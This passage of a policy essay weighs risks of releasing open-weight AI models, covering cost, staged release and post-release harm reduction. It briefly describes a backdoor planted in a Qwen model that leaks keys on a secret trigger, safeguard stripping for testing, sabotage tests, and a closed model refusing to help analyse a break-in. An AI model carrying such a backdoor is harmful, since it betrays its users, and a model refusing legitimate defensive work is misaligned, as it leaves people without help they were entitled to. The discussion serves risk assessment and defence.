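An open model can add risk without being more capable than its rivals if it is cheaper to run. For tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude and 28 cents for DeepSeek. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek, and no provider could close the attacker's account.

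Because small increases in risk can add up across releases, Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. Developers could compare every new model with the models anyone could download on a fixed date, such as January 1, 2025, as well as with its current competitors.

### The dispute of July 2026

The debut of Kimi K3 in July 2026 set off a public debate about whether the US should restrict open-weight models. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights increase competition and give customers control over their data and their choice of supplier. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are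 hard to trace or reverse, but they don't think this justifies a ban.

Dario Amodei doesn't want a ban either. In a post on Anthropic's website that month, he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

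Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that White House adviser David Sacks and others accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and many other signatories host or build on these models. But Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's main rivals in closed models, also signed after first abstaining.

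The two sides disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories compare models to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. That comparison works for a flaw that hurts the model's own user, such as a tendency to write insecure code, because the user wants the repair. But someone who wants help with a weapon has no reason to install a safer version, so the comparison works badly for missing safeguards.

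Amodei's main counterexample is biology. He worries that capable models could help someone quickly use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. In computer security, a defender with a good model can often find and repair a flaw within days, although users may take months to install the repair. A delay of a few months could therefore help a great deal against hacking but very little against a pandemic. If a model could clearly help novices start a pandemic, its developer should withhold the weights until a defence exists, which might mean never publishing them.

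If defenders need capable models, a developer can give them access before everyone else, but it is hard to decide who counts as a defender. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model in July because a closed one had refused to help it analyse a break-in. To help in a case like this, a programme for vetted defenders would have to admit a company in the middle of an attack. Small hospitals or volunteer programmers might never apply.

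### When should a government block a release?

Dries Buytaert, who created the website software Drupal, thinks governments should rarely block a release. In *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on his site dri.es, he argues that duties should fall on whoever controls each decision. Developers would test their models, download sites would check where files came from, and companies that build products on a model would limit what it can do without a person's approval. Users would be responsible for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars that serve alcohol have different duties.

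Before blocking a release, Buytaert wants clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty or similarly severe harm much easier than it is with what people can already use. He also wants clear evidence that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, rather than shift access to another country. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed the first threshold, but he expected one to do so eventually.

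Dividing up the duties works well while someone responsible still has control. It fails if the last person with control is the attacker, and Buytaert accepts that the release of a very dangerous model could be the last time anyone else has control. His demand for clear evidence is also hard to reconcile with irreversibility. In the Larch example, a 2% chance of finding a hazard falls well short of clear evidence, yet it justifies a three-month delay if the damage would be large enough.

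The demand makes more sense for a permanent ban than for a short delay. A government that delays a harmless model by three months can correct most of its mistake by letting the developer publish, although a start-up might fail in the meantime or customers might commit themselves to a closed supplier. Weak evidence can still reasonably justify a short delay, but a longer one should need stronger evidence, and a permanent ban even stronger evidence.

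The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes matching a model's openness to its demonstrated safety. Under the proposal, by Özcan and colleagues, developers could publish most models freely. If a frontier model exceeded a danger threshold but would be valuable to science, only credentialed researchers could download its weights, and they would apply for access much as they now do for the medical records in UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't expose the weights. Government safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests together with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

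Weights shared as restricted downloads can leak, as LLaMA's did. Sandboxes are safer because the weights aren't downloaded, but they suit fewer kinds of research. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel are more convincing when they argue for common standards. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. If each company sets its own threshold, the least cautious one decides what everybody can download.

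### Staged release, step by step

In a staged release, a developer widens access gradually and looks for reasons to stop before it takes the irreversible step. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines, an American AI company, plans to do this. The company says it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or what should pause a release. The last column of this table lists findings that would be good reasons to stop.

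| Stage | What the developer can learn | Reasons to go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | What the model can do without its safeguards | It gives much more dangerous help than any model people can already download, or the testers can't tell |
| Vetted partners | Which dangers the developer missed and who needs protection | Partners find serious flaws in common systems faster than anyone can repair them, or a danger with no practical defence |
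| Hosted access | How the public uses and misuses the model | Filters are all that stops users from getting help with grave harm, or customers' fine-tuning brings out a dangerous ability |
| Published weights | Only what other people report | Too late to stop |

The developer should start its internal tests by removing the model's safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Before publishing its models Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of them to comply with harmful requests. It found that these versions gave no help with hacking or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models already gave. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling for problems such as harm to vulnerable users and attempts by the model to sabotage its work.

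Safety reviews of open models can be useful even though attackers will strip out the safeguards, because reviewers can test the stripped model, as Thinking Machines did. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives a weaker reply to people who think these reviews are pointless. It correctly notes that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. The US government's voluntary review programme apparently leaves out open-weight models altogether.

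**Vetted partners.** On August 14, 2026, Z.AI announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave its security partners early access and let volunteers who maintain open-source software ask for a GLM model to scan their code, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended. On ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor and 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

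Z.AI's two-week delay was better than none, but the company announced a length of time rather than a condition for release. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Programmers may already have fixed some of these, but they could hardly have fixed them all and persuaded users to update within two weeks. A better rule would have been to wait until the most important fixes were in wide use, with a deadline to limit the delay.

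In September, after GLM-5.3's weights had been released, Anthropic argued in a report that the model posed a major cyberattack risk, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, and a risk of attacks does not mean that any have occurred. But Z.AI's own scores give reason to take the warning seriously.

The UK and US government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot still hosted it and published their results four days before the weights came out (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 didn't achieve full control of the target program in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models, tested without their safeguards, did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5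 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

Those results were reassuring, though the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run. They also show that outside testers can learn a lot in a week. If K3 had matched the best closed models, the governments would have had four days to persuade Moonshot to wait.

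Hosting a model also lets its developer watch for misuse, but a patient attacker can avoid the hosted service and wait for the weights. Three months without detected misuse is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe to release. The developer can learn more by taking the requests its filters blocked and running them on an unfiltered copy in a secure setting, to see how the model would have answered.

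Thinking Machines recommends another step before publication, which is to let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers. This satisfies many people who want open weights to adapt a model, and the provider can still cut off their access. It doesn't help customers who want independence from the provider. Thinking Machines has a commercial reason to recommend this, since it sells such a service, called Tinker.

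### Can one developer afford to wait?

A common objection to staged release is that rivals won't wait. If a comparable model is about to appear, a long delay mostly hurts the careful developer. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten China too. Z.AI's delay is modest evidence that a Chinese developer will sometimes wait without an order from the US government.

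Delays also make it hard for customers to plan. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, the laboratories would get protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. The evaluators would need freedom to miss the date, or the schedule would press them to pass a model they doubted.

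### What reduces harm after release

If a developer discovers a hazard after publishing the weights, it has to rely on measures that work without a recall.

**Early access for defenders** has to begin before publication, but its benefits continue afterwards. An attacker who downloads the model in August can't exploit a flaw that a programmer repaired in June. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

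**Rules for hosts and deployers** reach people who run a model openly. A government could require cloud companies to filter dangerous requests and check who is renting enough chips to run a very large model. These rules would miss criminals who use private machines, but few criminals own the equipment K3 needs.

Businesses that use open models also need protection from tampered copies. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small Qwen model using a public dataset and one rented chip. When a secret trigger appeared while the altered model was running in a coding tool, the model leaked the project's passwords and keys. Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to check a cryptographic signature before they test a model's behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A signature would expose this kind of tampering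 after publication, but not a backdoor added by the original developer.

**Incident sharing** partly makes up for the developer's inability to see how people use downloaded models. Tse and colleagues suggest using misuse of comparable hosted models as a clue to how downloaded ones may be misused. If a closed developer sees criminals using its model to write a new kind of scam message, it can warn banks, which can then look for the same messages from open models. Companies may hesitate to report incidents that embarrass them or help their competitors, so a government might need to require reports or keep them confidential.

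**Protecting likely targets** works against misuse of any model, including stolen and distilled ones. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, since someone who has learned how to make a virus may still need to buy the material. They also want stronger computer security at power grids and nuclear plants. A buyer can look for a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders, but screening is a physical obstacle that fine-tuning a model can't remove.

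Better protection also changes how long a developer should wait. If locksmiths replaced enough vulnerable locks to reduce Larch's damage from 400 units to 100, three more months of hosting would bring a benefit of only 2 units and a loss of 3. The developer could then publish the weights immediately. If the locks were on hospital medicine cabinets and nobody had started replacing them, the developer should hold the weights back.
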